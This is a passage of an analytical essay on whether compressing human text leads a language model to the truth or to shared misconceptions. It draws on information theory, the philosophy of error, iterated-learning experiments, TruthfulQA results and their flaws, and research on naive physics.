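with a difference that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. The reason is easiest to see with probabilities. The probability of the pair is the probability of t times the probability of e given t, but it is also the probability of e times the probability of t given e. Taking minus the logarithm of each product gives the two sides of the equation.

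The two conditional terms don't have to be equal. Take a table of the populations of 10,000 towns, each with up to 100,000 people. The exact table takes about 166,000 bits. Given that table, a version rounded to the nearest thousand takes almost no extra bits, since one instruction generates it. The rounded table takes only 66,000 bits on its own, but the exact table then takes about 100,000 more, because rounding has destroyed the last three digits of every entry. Describing the error given the truth therefore takes far fewer bits than describing the truth given the error, but sending both takes about 166,000 bits in either order.

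This is the central objection to relying on the third premise alone.

One possible answer is that the theorem assumes unlimited computing time. Two large primes determine their product, and the product determines the primes, so either can stand in for the other with almost no extra bits. But multiplying is easy and factoring isn't, so a program that has to finish quickly should store the primes. Lee and Romashchenko (2005), in *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, study whether the symmetry survives for several kinds of complexity with limits on running time, and construct hypothetical settings in which it fails. The order may therefore matter for a neural network. However, a time limit favors whichever account makes the others easy to compute, which need not be the true one. Turning a textbook's correct statement into a common misconception, or the reverse, takes no hard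 computation.

### Fifty versions of one truth

A better reply depends on the number of errors. Suppose the truth about some subject takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 50 writers each get it wrong independently, with errors that take 100 bits each to describe. A compressor that stores the truth once, plus each writer's error, needs 1,000 + 50 × 100 = 6,000 bits.

Now suppose that the compressor stores the first writer's version instead and derives the rest from that. The first version takes about 1,000 bits, if its change replaces part of the truth with something equally long. Each of the other 49 takes about 200 bits, half to undo the first writer's change and half to make its own, so the total is about 10,800 bits. The compressor can bring the total back to 6,000 by undoing the first writer's change once, for 100 bits, which recovers the truth, and then deriving the other 49 versions from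 the truth at 100 bits each. Starting from an error therefore takes no more bits than starting from the truth, provided that the compressor reconstructs the truth and derives the other versions from it.

With two versions, both methods take 1,200 bits. Reconstructing the truth then saves 100 bits for each further version. So in this example, storing the truth shortens the description once there are three versions, even if nobody wrote the truth down.

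Astronomy has a real case of roughly this kind. The yearly motion that Ptolemy attributed to the Sun also appears in his separate models of all five planets, as an epicycle for some and as the larger circle for others. Copernicus could replace all of these with one moving Earth, which none of Ptolemy's models contained. Editors of ancient texts reason the same way when the original is lost. They compare copies whose scribes made different mistakes, and reconstruct the manuscript that all the copies descend from.

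That manuscript may contain mistakes, however, and comparing its descendants won't reveal them. The 50 versions have the same limitation. If all the writers make the same 100-bit change, the compressor can store the false version once, in 1,000 bits, and use it for everyone. Storing the truth and then the change would take 1,100. If 60 bits of each change are common to everyone and 40 are the writer's own, the best starting point is a version that already contains the common error. The total is then 3,000 bits, compared with 3,060 if the truth and the common error are stored separately. In general, a compressor reconstructs whatever the versions have in common. That is the truth only if the errors are independent, and errors aren't independent when people learn a misconception from each other.

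The example also makes the common part easy to separate out, because every version is the truth with a small change. Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, gives a new proof of Gács and Körner's result that such a separation isn't always possible. Two strings can share information that no separate string captures, and Muchnik shows that there are many such pairs. This weakens the inference from Sutskever's point about shared structure to a world model. A compressor might save bits by using what two bodies of text share, even if it could extract no single account of the world from them.

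### Davidson and Fodor on error

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make sense of people's mistakes only if we take most of their beliefs to be true. In his example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but the second mast stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. To decide which, we have to assume that he has many other beliefs and that they are correct. Davidson added in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that if ancient people believed nothing that we believe about the Earth, it isn't clear that it was the Earth they thought was flat.

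If Davidson is right, anyone who makes a mistake also holds many true beliefs, which determine what the mistake is about. This partly supports the third premise, because someone who has the truth already has that background. But the background may be quite ordinary. Whoever wrote the entry on Esrum-Hellerup needed true beliefs about Denmark, music and dictionaries, and these hardly help with the invented part.

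Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), objected to interpreting people so as to make as many of their beliefs as possible come out true. Suppose a guest arriving at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, where the guest can't see him. If we maximized truth, we would interpret the guest as speaking correctly about a man he has never seen. Grandy says we should instead attribute to the guest the mistake that someone in his position would naturally make. Grandy's approach doesn't imply that most beliefs are true, but it fits the compression argument rather better than Davidson's principle does, since the error follows from the facts plus what the guest could see.

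Davidson's principle also seems to allow two people who share a misconception to understand each other perfectly. He replied that even an omniscient interpreter would have to find us mostly right to understand us. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton answered in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985) that the possibility of such an interpreter doesn't show that our actual beliefs are mostly true. Even if they are, that doesn't settle which side is right when people disagree about a particular question.

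Jerry Fodor's theory is a more promising reply to the symmetry objection because it gives the dependence a direction. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), he tried to explain how a thought can mean *horse* even though cows sometimes cause it on dark nights. He proposed that the false uses depend on the true ones, but not the reverse. If horses didn't cause us to think *horse*, cows on dark nights wouldn't either, but horses would still cause the thought if we stopped confusing cows with them.

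Lynne Rudder Baker tested this in *Has Content Been Naturalized?* (1991) with the case of someone who learns the word "cat" entirely from lifelike robots and then meets a real cat. It is hard to say whether applying the word to real cats depends on applying it to robots, or the reverse. The case is also awkward for the compression argument, because the learner's whole experience of the subject comes from counterfeits.

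Even if Fodor has an answer, his theory covers only part of what the third premise needs. It applies to misidentifications, such as calling a cow a horse, but someone who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia applies each word to the right thing and still says something false. The dependence he describes also concerns what would happen if certain causal links were broken, whereas a predictor is trained only on what people actually wrote. It can learn how often writers name Canberra and how often they name Sydney, but those frequencies would be the same whichever answer depended on the other.

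## Misconceptions that many people share and repeat

Popular misconceptions hardly vary at all. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the compression argument, which is that errors are too varied for any false account to describe human text as briefly as the truth does. Thousands of people have written, in nearly the same words, that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and a compressor that has stored the claim once needs only a few bits for each repetition. By contrast, when a copyist swaps two digits in a birth year, nobody else makes the same mistake, so storing it doesn't help to predict any other text.

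### The break-even for a repeated claim

Suppose a model that already encodes English and the concepts of knuckles and arthritis needs 60 more bits to store the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose also that storing the myth saves 20 bits each time someone states it. Three repetitions then offset the storage, and 10,000 repetitions save about 200,000 bits. If 10,000 people had each made a different 60-bit mistake, encoding the mistakes would take 600,000 bits, and storing one wouldn't shorten the rest.

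The correct claim, that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, might also have 60 bits of content and save 20 bits per statement. If only 100 writers state it, storing it saves about 2,000 bits. A good compressor therefore stores both claims, though the myth saves about a hundred times as much. Whether a claim is true doesn't affect the calculation.

A model that stores both the myth and the truth also needs a selector to predict which one a writer will state. If nothing in the text indicates which, the shortest code gives the myth a probability of 99% and the truth 1%, to match their frequencies. The selector then takes about 810 bits for all 10,100 statements. Storing the truth still shortens the description by about 1,100 bits, but the model's default answer is the myth.

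Context can make the truth more probable than the myth. If medical reference works contain 80 of the 100 correct statements and only 20 statements of the myth, the best probability to assign to the truth is 80% in those works and about 0.2% everywhere else.

These figures don't account for the possibility that the truth may follow from other things the model has stored. A model that has learned how joints work might need far fewer than 60 bits to add the fact about knuckles. But this saving varies by subject (nothing else about Australia implies that its capital is Canberra), and stored knowledge can also reduce the bits needed for a myth. Cracking sounds like damage, and plenty of accurate text connects damaged joints with arthritis.

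Small models trained from scratch also fail to filter out a repeated falsehood. When Krestnikov paired every correct answer with one from a consistent false rule, the models assigned the correct answers between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone.

### What retelling does to a claim

A mistake has to be easy to remember to survive many retellings, so popular misconceptions may be shorter and more regular than the errors people make on their own.

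Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, studied retelling with a method called serial reproduction, which he described in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a passage twice and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person did the same with that version, and so on down a chain. Bartlett's best-known passage was *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American story that his English readers found strange. It became shorter and more conventional with retelling, because people dropped unfamiliar details or replaced them with familiar ones. Bartlett noted that the form of a passage becomes fixed very quickly if people reproduce it often, but may go on changing almost indefinitely if they leave long intervals between reproductions. People repeat popular misconceptions often, so we should expect the wording to be fairly stable and therefore easy to predict.

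A story that has already been retold many times should also change less in the next few retellings. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* tested this with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, in which a driver picks up a passenger who turns out to be a ghost. Over five reproductions, people recalled this story better than *The War of the Ghosts*, though not perfectly. Some of them may have heard it before, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier retelling. Ost and Costall also point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett didn't think memory always distorts.

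Retelling can preserve an error while accurate details are lost. *Bartlett revisited* used lists of words that are all associated with a word not on the list, as "bed" and "dream" are with "sleep". People often "remember" the missing word. As the lists were passed along a chain of people, each person recalled fewer of the real words but recalled the missing word about as often as before, so it made up a growing share of what they recalled.

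The linguist Simon Kirby and his colleagues have measured compressibility directly. In one experiment, Tamariz and Kirby asked people to reproduce an abstract drawing, and each copy became the next person's original. Some people could see the original while they drew, and others had to draw from memory. The researchers scanned the drawings and compressed the files. The compressed files became steadily smaller along the chains that relied on memory, but not along the others. *Culture: Copying, Compression, and Conventionality* concludes that learning makes the drawings more compressible, while reproducing them introduces random changes.

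Kirby, Cornish and Smith did something similar with invented languages in 2008. They gave 27 moving shapes random names, taught a volunteer half of the names, and asked for all 27. The volunteer's answers became the language for the next person, and so on for ten generations. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reports that the languages became much easier to learn by losing words. They stopped distinguishing colors, for instance, and some ended with as few as two words. This result comes from only four chains, and a reanalysis in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* attributes some changes in the 2008 data to chance in such a small sample.

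A language with two words is of little use for communication, so Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, added a game. Pairs of people learned names for 12 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of four textures. They then took turns sending a name, and the partner had to pick the right picture. A new pair then learned the names that one of them had ended up using. Over the generations, the languages developed a beginning for each shape and an ending for each texture, as in "egewawa", "megawawa" and "gamenewawa". When the same pair played throughout, they kept an unrelated name for nearly every picture.

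A simulation of a toy language with four meanings gave the same pattern. Four unrelated words take 67.29 bits to describe, a regular system 55.2, and a single word for everything 38.55. Learning alone led the simulated speakers to the single word, communication alone led them to the unrelated words, and the two together led them to the regular system.

Languages may become regular even without new generations of learners. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019), groups of four people talked in changing pairs about a growing set of things. The languages they developed became regular within a single generation, presumably because nobody could remember a separate name for everything with every partner. A misconception might therefore get simpler just by circulating among many people.

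Even a weak preference for simple claims could have a large effect. In a mathematical model that Kirby reviews, each learner starts with a slight bias towards regular languages, infers a language from a few examples, and produces examples for the next learner. The languages end up far more regular than the bias would suggest. The strength of the bias doesn't affect the result, but the number of examples does, because learners who see fewer have to fill in more for themselves.

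### From languages to beliefs

Any name for a triangle works in an invented language if both speakers use it, but a belief can be false, and people can check some beliefs against the world. They won't believe for long that a particular bridge is closed if it's open. The belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is much harder to disprove in everyday life, so the findings about languages probably apply best to beliefs like this.

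Some experiments study something closer to beliefs. *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments* describes one in which people learned the personality traits of cartoon aliens of various shapes and colors, and each passed on what they remembered to the next person in a chain of seven. Some traits were lost, and the rest became more systematic and easier to remember. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes another in which people retold a story with some details that fitted gender stereotypes and some that didn't. The first two people in a chain reproduced the details that didn't fit, but later retellings favored those that did.

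Stories can also change what people believe about the real world. *Stories in Action* reports a study in which people read a fictional account of a kidnapping that contained some false claims about the world. These claims weakened readers' belief in the corresponding truths, and two weeks later the readers were more certain of their changed beliefs.

Some misconceptions are wrong because they omit a distinction, and the omission also makes them shorter than the truth. The belief that antibiotics cure any infection leaves out the difference between bacteria and viruses, much as the shrinking languages left out color. But retelling shortens true claims too, and "smoking causes cancer" is as short as any myth. The experiments therefore suggest that popular claims have short descriptions, not that false claims have shorter ones than true claims. This is enough for the rebuttal, because the fourth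 premise requires shared falsehoods to have longer descriptions than truths.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

A language model can give a false answer because it hasn't learned its training text well enough. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. It can also repeat an error that it has learned from the text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. Better prediction should get rid of mistakes like the one in multiplication but make imitative falsehoods more common.

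To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, so the 58% overstates how often GPT-3 gave a correct answer. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

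Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model scored 17% lower than one a sixtieth of its size. Answers from different sizes of GPT-3 show how this happens. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

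Only part of this decline comes from small models avoiding the question. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't avoid answering, although none did significantly better than guessing. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and rewording the questions made little difference, which suggests that the decline wasn't caused by the researchers selecting questions with odd wording that confused GPT-3 in particular. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, the larger models were more truthful than the smaller ones.

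This is good evidence that in 2021 a better predictor of web text was more likely to repeat the misconceptions in that text. The break-even calculation gives the same result. A larger model can store more of the claims that people repeat, and when nothing in the context favors the truth, it gives the most frequent claim.

### Newer models and flaws in the benchmark

The trend has not lasted. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, which are trained only to predict text. They are less sure that this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to make it substantially more truthful. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close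 to the human level.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real, because the benchmark has several flaws. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and several wrong ones, which were often paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner examined 256 of the questions. He estimated that two tricks, choosing the odd one out and eliminating any answer that implies another, would get 79.6% right without seeing the question. His own program got about two thirds right. GPT-4 scored 60% when it came out, and the record in November 2024 was 80.8%.

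Evans and colleagues responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong one. They found that nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old, which suggests that the models hadn't been relying on the tricks. But the new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. It identified the right answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, mostly by counting negative words. This weakness is partly unavoidable, since the truthful answer to a question about a myth is often "No".

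That figure is higher than the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, where Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small IBM model, led with 66.9%. The two numbers measure different things, and the leaderboard probably leaves out the strongest models of the time, since its top score is so low.

The pattern in the answers can also mislead researchers who use the benchmark to train truth detectors. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs of answers in which the false answer contained negatives and the true one was a plain positive statement. A detector built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA picked the true answer in only 27% of the pairs. After the researchers removed the most revealing questions from the training set, which left 476 of 790, the figure rose to 45%.

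Many models have probably seen the test as well. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of the test's multiple-choice items online, and its search misses some items that people can find by hand. Across the 12 benchmarks it checked, models tended to do better on items that were online. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. Turner found 19 questions out of 256 whose answers depend on an unstated date. Other questions have nothing to do with misconceptions, such as one about the most popular American cereal without the letter "c" in its name.

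Models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably much better than GPT-3 at answering questions about common misconceptions, but TruthfulQA scores are a poor measure of how much better. Part of any improvement in scores may come from training on the benchmark's answers, which are now on the web along with the myths they correct.

### Corrections and debunkings

Those published answers illustrate the best reply to the rebuttal. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, including text that repeats the myth and the fact-checking sites, medical textbooks and forum posts that correct it. A model that has stored only the myth does badly on the corrections.

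Suppose 500 web pages state the knuckle myth and then correct it. A model that lacks the correct claim needs an extra 20 bits for each page, or 10,000 in total. A model that has both claims can also learn to predict the myth and then its correction after "contrary to popular belief", so the selector takes almost no bits. The shortest description of all this text therefore includes the myth as something people say, alongside the fact that contradicts it. A model that can also identify the type of source could predict which of the two will appear in other text.

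This is a good reply to the claim that a compressor would contain nothing but the myth. It doesn't show that the model marks the right claim as true, because a correction is also a claim that people make. Many textbooks have "corrected" the idea that medieval scholars knew the Earth was round, when in fact they did. Anti-vaccination websites debunk accurate statements in much the same style that doctors use to debunk false ones. A predictor needs to learn which writers reject which claims, and that gives it the truth only to the extent that the writers making the corrections are right.

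The reply also depends on how many corrections there are. With the figures used earlier, storing the correct claim takes 60 bits, and three correct statements save enough to offset this if the context always shows which claim is coming. If the context gives no clue, the model also needs nearly 12 bits per correct statement to distinguish it from 10,000 repetitions of the myth, and the number of statements required rises to eight. With fewer corrections than required, the shortest description leaves out the correct claim unless that claim follows from something else the model has stored.

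Many misconceptions may rarely be corrected in the training data, because they are too minor for anyone to debunk or because the people who know better publish elsewhere. The reply fails completely when the experts are wrong too. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most of them. A model trained only on earlier text would have no debunkings to learn from. It would have some of the evidence, because a few pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs decades before. But a compressor could encode those reports as isolated observations, unconnected to ulcers, and still save bits on every textbook by storing the wrong cause.

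## Whether naive theories are coherent or fragmentary

Anyone who accepted the theory that stress causes ulcers could also derive wrong answers about what patients should eat, which drugs would cure them and why their ulcers came back. A coherent false theory like this takes few bits relative to how much it predicts, because one short rule generates many wrong answers, including answers to new questions. The myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, by contrast, predicts little else. If most misconceptions are isolated in this way, a compressor has to store each one separately, along with the situations that bring it to mind.

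Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people's untaught ideas about science are coherent or fragmentary. Most of the evidence concerns motion, force and the shape of the Earth.

### Impetus

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In the best-known problem, a ball shoots out of a curved tube. The correct path is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways after it leaves the tube. More than half of the students had striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses, and many believed that an object would keep curving with no force acting on it. Across several similar studies, about 36% of predicted paths were curved, and 49% among people with no physics education.

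McCloskey later attributed such answers to a single theory, which resembles a medieval one. According to this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus gradually fades, so the object slows down and stops.

The same two sentences account for mistakes on other problems. Ioannides and Vosniadou's *The Changing Meanings of Force* describes a study in which 34 first-year engineering students drew the forces on a coin thrown straight up. Ignoring the air, the only force on the coin after it leaves the hand is gravity. Only 12% of the students got this right, and 90% of the others added an upward force, which some called "the force of the throw". In two other groups that had finished a mechanics course, 28% and 30% were right. In New Zealand, more than half of a group aged 7 to 19 thought a force inside a golf ball pushes it along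 in flight.

If people used one theory to answer all these problems, a person's answer to one should predict their answer to the next, but often it doesn't. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, cite a study by Michael Ranney in which people predicted the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go. Only 20% made matching predictions. Even when people called the two situations "fundamentally similar", they drew the same path only 31% of the time. People also tend to draw a straight path for water leaving a curved garden hose, though many draw a curved path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (1985) that adults judge the tube problem better when they watch the ball move than when they look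 at still pictures.

Many people give answers that fit the impetus theory, but a compressor that stored the theory would still need information about when each person will use it.

### The shape of the Earth

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from children. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 children aged 6 to 11. Each child answered 48 questions, some of which called for drawings, according to *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that 49 of the children (82%) consistently used one of a few models of the Earth. Some children thought the Earth was a flat disc or rectangle. Others thought there were two Earths, a flat one that we live on and a round one in the sky. Others described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, or a ball flattened at the top and bottom.

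*Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (1994) traces children's models of the Earth to two assumptions from everyday life, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. Children who believe in two Earths keep both assumptions and add the second Earth to accommodate what adults tell them. Children who believe the Earth is hollow accept that it needs no support but still think people would fall off the outside.

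If this is right, children's mistakes about the Earth are very compressible. Given the scientific model and the two assumptions, each false model takes few extra bits to describe. Specifying which of six models a child holds then takes at most 2.6 bits, and most of her 48 answers follow from that model. If her answers were independent yes-or-no choices with even odds, they would take 48 bits.

In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (2003), Nobes, Moore and colleagues argue that Vosniadou and Brewer's method created much of the consistency they found. Vosniadou and Brewer adjusted their definitions of the models after looking at the answers, and allowed each child one answer that didn't fit. Some questions also overlapped, so a child who had shown where people live would probably put her home town in the same place. Drawing is a problem too, because children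 who know the Earth is a ball may not know how to draw people all around it.

Nobes and colleagues therefore gave 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London a choice of plastic models: a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc. They then asked whether you could fall off the edge of the world, whether people can live all over it, and whether the sky is all around or only on top. The answers can be combined in 24 ways. If the answers are independent, the expected frequency of each combination is the product of the frequencies of its parts. For example, 85% of the children chose the ball, 67% said you can't fall off, 71% said people can live all over and 53% put the sky all around. Multiplying these gives an expected 21% of children with all four answers correct, and 27% actually got them all right.

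Overall, 35.8% of the children gave a combination of answers that fitted one of the mental models, compared with the 31.2% expected if their answers were independent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only one child gave the full set of flat-Earth answers. No child chose both the ball and the disc, as a child who believed in two Earths might have done.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Is the world round or flat?* reports that even the youngest of 59 children aged 6 to 8 preferred scientific answers when they could choose from a full range. In *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009) gave the children's test to adults, who also produced naive answers. Few adults believe that we live inside a hollow ball, so the test probably caused some of the children's odd answers. *Is the earth flat or round?* (Panagiotaki, 2003) concludes that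 differences in testing can explain why the two camps disagree.

However, another group, which included Vosniadou and Brewer, had children make the Earth out of clay or choose from ready-made models, and still found flat discs and hollow spheres, though no double Earths. Forced choices also have their own bias, because a child may pick the ball after hearing that the Earth is round, without being able to use that fact to work out where people can live. An open question about an unfamiliar situation tests whether she can. So the original figure of 82% is probably too high, but the London results may understate how coherent children's answers are when they have to think them through.

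### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, a science education researcher at Berkeley, has the best-developed account of fragmentary knowledge. He thinks intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small ideas abstracted from common experience, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One example is that more effort gets more result. People see such ideas as just how things are and don't think they need an explanation. Each comes to mind as a whole when a situation cues it. On this account, the impetus theory is about half a dozen p-prims that happen to work together in one class of problems but often don't in others.

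In interviews by diSessa and colleagues, everyone from preschool to high school said that a block moves in the direction you push it. The interviewers then asked which way a yo-yo standing on its edge would roll if you gently pulled its string, which ran out to the right from under the axle. All six high school students said it would roll left, away from the pull, but it actually rolls right. The round shape had apparently cued the idea that a pull makes round things spin, which displaced the idea that things go where you pull them.

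Only three of the eight preschoolers made the same mistake, so people seem to acquire the misleading idea as they learn more about spinning things. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) reports a similar pattern with the curved tube, where preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as college students and school-age children did worse.

In another pair of problems, a ball whirls in a circle on the end of a string, or rolls in a circle inside a tube. To a physicist these are the same, since something forces the ball towards the center in both. But 12 of the 18 older participants who answered said that the forces were different, and those who said which was larger chose the string, which visibly pulls the ball, while the tube seems only to guide it.

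### The dispute over force

Ioannides and Vosniadou asked nearly the same questions as diSessa and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. In the earlier study, from 2002, Ioannides and Vosniadou showed 105 Greek children aged 4 to 15 drawings of objects that were resting, falling, flying through the air or being pushed, and asked whether there was a force on each. They found that 88.6% of the children used the word "force" consistently across 27 questions, in one of seven ways. Younger children tended to think of force as something big or heavy objects contain, and older ones as something objects acquire when they move.

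diSessa and colleagues put a shorter version to 30 Americans, from preschool to high school, and expected much the same result. Only five fitted any of the seven meanings exactly. After the researchers left out the preschoolers and allowed two mismatches in ten sets of questions, 10 of the remaining 21 fitted, and nine of these had the vaguest meaning, gravity plus some other force. When asked about two blocks leaning on each other, eight of those nine gave seven different patterns of answers. So even where a label fitted, it was a poor guide to how someone would answer a new question.

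The answers weren't random, however. Random answers would have produced almost no matches between participants, but there were 11. diSessa and colleagues estimate that this fits a population with 15 to 20 distinct patterns, more than Ioannides and Vosniadou's seven but far fewer than one per person.

Nobody knows why the two studies disagree so much. The American interviewers may have given people more time to reconsider. Greek children also learn about force earlier in school, and the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength, which may encourage them to think of force as something a large stone has. There is some evidence that results depend on where a study is done. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) reports that earlier studies found differences between every city and country they compared, although Clark et al.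 found none between two cities in Turkey.

Ioannides and Vosniadou accept that people have thousands of separate experiences of the physical world, but think children organize at least some of them into narrow theories. diSessa and colleagues accept that some intuitive ideas apply very widely. They also report a study in which people's predictions changed with the context while their explanations stayed fairly consistent. People write down far more explanations than predictions of where a ball will land, so misconceptions may look more coherent in the text used to train language models than they are in people's heads.

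### Theories and fragments in bits

Suppose 1,000 people each answer 100 questions about motion, five from each of 20 kinds of problem. An answer takes 10 bits to write out. The true theory takes 300 bits and always gives the right answer, but 40% of the people's answers are wrong. The wrong answers might come from 400 people who apply a false theory, also 300 bits long, to every question. They could also come from 20 fragments, one for each kind of problem. Each fragment takes 100 bits, 60 to state the idea and 40 to specify the kind of problem that triggers it.

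The selector depends on how the fragments are distributed. The same 400 people might have all 20, or each person might have a different mixture. The fragments might also come to mind unpredictably, so that a person answers the same kind of problem correctly one minute and wrongly the next.

| Source of the wrong answers | True theory | False content | Selector | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
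| One false theory, the same 400 people | 300 | 300 | 970 | about 1,600 |
| 20 fragments, the same 400 people | 300 | 2,000 | 970 | about 3,300 |
| 20 fragments, a different mixture for each person | 300 | 2,000 | 19,400 | about 21,700 |
| 20 fragments, unpredictable from question to question | 300 | 2,000 | 97,100 | about 99,400 |

Breaking the false theory into fragments adds only 1,700 bits. Without the fragments, a compressor would have to write out 40,000 wrong answers at 10 bits each, or 400,000 bits in all, so it should store the fragments in every case. Even a thousand fragments would take only 100,000 bits, which is tiny compared with the text that a language model trains on.

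Fragmentary errors take more bits to describe because they vary between people and between occasions. The American results on force probably belong between the third and fourth rows. Picking one of 20 patterns takes about 4.3 bits per person, compared with 2.8 for one of Ioannides and Vosniadou's seven meanings. Also, 4 of the 21 older participants changed their answer when the interviewers repeated an identical question, so even someone who knew the first answer would need about 0.7 bits for the second.

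But these bits don't favor the truth, because a compressor that had stored only the true theory would need the same selector. Fragmentation also doesn't favor the truth when nearly everyone has the same fragment, as with the high school students' answers about the yo-yo. If all 1,000 people had all 20 fragments, there would be nothing to select. The shortest description would be the 2,000 bits of fragments, and it wouldn't include the true theory.

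Fragmentation does make true answers more likely on unfamiliar questions. A coherent false theory implies an answer to a 21st kind of problem, which competes with the true answer, while the 20 fragments imply none. A model that had stored both the fragments and the true theory could use only the theory. This helps the compression argument, which is meant to show that a model could find truths its sources missed, but only if enough people answer the other questions correctly for the true theory to be worth storing.

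### Language models that imitate students

Education researchers want teachers to be able to practice on language models that make the same mistakes as real pupils. Their experiments test whether a model can follow a wrong rule consistently.

Telling a model to play a pupil with a particular misconception doesn't work well. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback: feedback on the pupil's misconception, feedback on a different misconception, and a bare statement that the answer is wrong. A convincing pupil should change her mind mainly after the first. The models corrected themselves at similarly high rates after all three, apparently dropping the misconception and working out the answer from what they already knew. Developers had trained these models to be helpful, so the result may reflect that training more than anything about prediction.

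Models do better when they are trained on mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generate artificial examples in which a misconception and a wrong answer must be consistent, so that each can be inferred from the other. Models trained on these examples became better at giving the wrong answer that follows from a stated misconception, and at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer.

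The most detailed test is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They wrote a program that solves simple equations step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 errors that psychologists have documented in pupils, much like the subtraction bugs in BUGGY. One error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to solve the equations correctly, and then trained them on the errors.

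With enough examples of a single error, the models could reproduce it more than 90% of the time on the problems where it applied. But they also began to get other problems wrong, including some where the error did not apply. Adding correct examples, in some cases only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely fixed this. In the terms of the table, the models learned the content of the fragment but needed further evidence to learn what triggers it. So a model may apply an error more broadly than the pupils who make it do.

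Learning ten errors at once did no such damage. The models' accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%, and they also learned to reproduce the errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that contrasting several errors helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning. This fits the calculation above, in which the shortest description contains both the true theory and the fragments. However, the models had already learned the correct method before they saw any errors, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have discovered it among the errors.

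All of this worked only when the training examples included the intermediate steps. When the examples gave only the question and the final wrong answer, the models reproduced the errors less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and some errors less than 1% of the time. A short rule connected each question to its answer, but the models didn't learn it. They might have with more training, since the networks that learned modular arithmetic were also trained only on final answers. Still, people often write their conclusions without the reasoning, and a model may then store the conclusions one by one, whether the rule behind them is true or false.

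## Experiments that train models on correct and false answers

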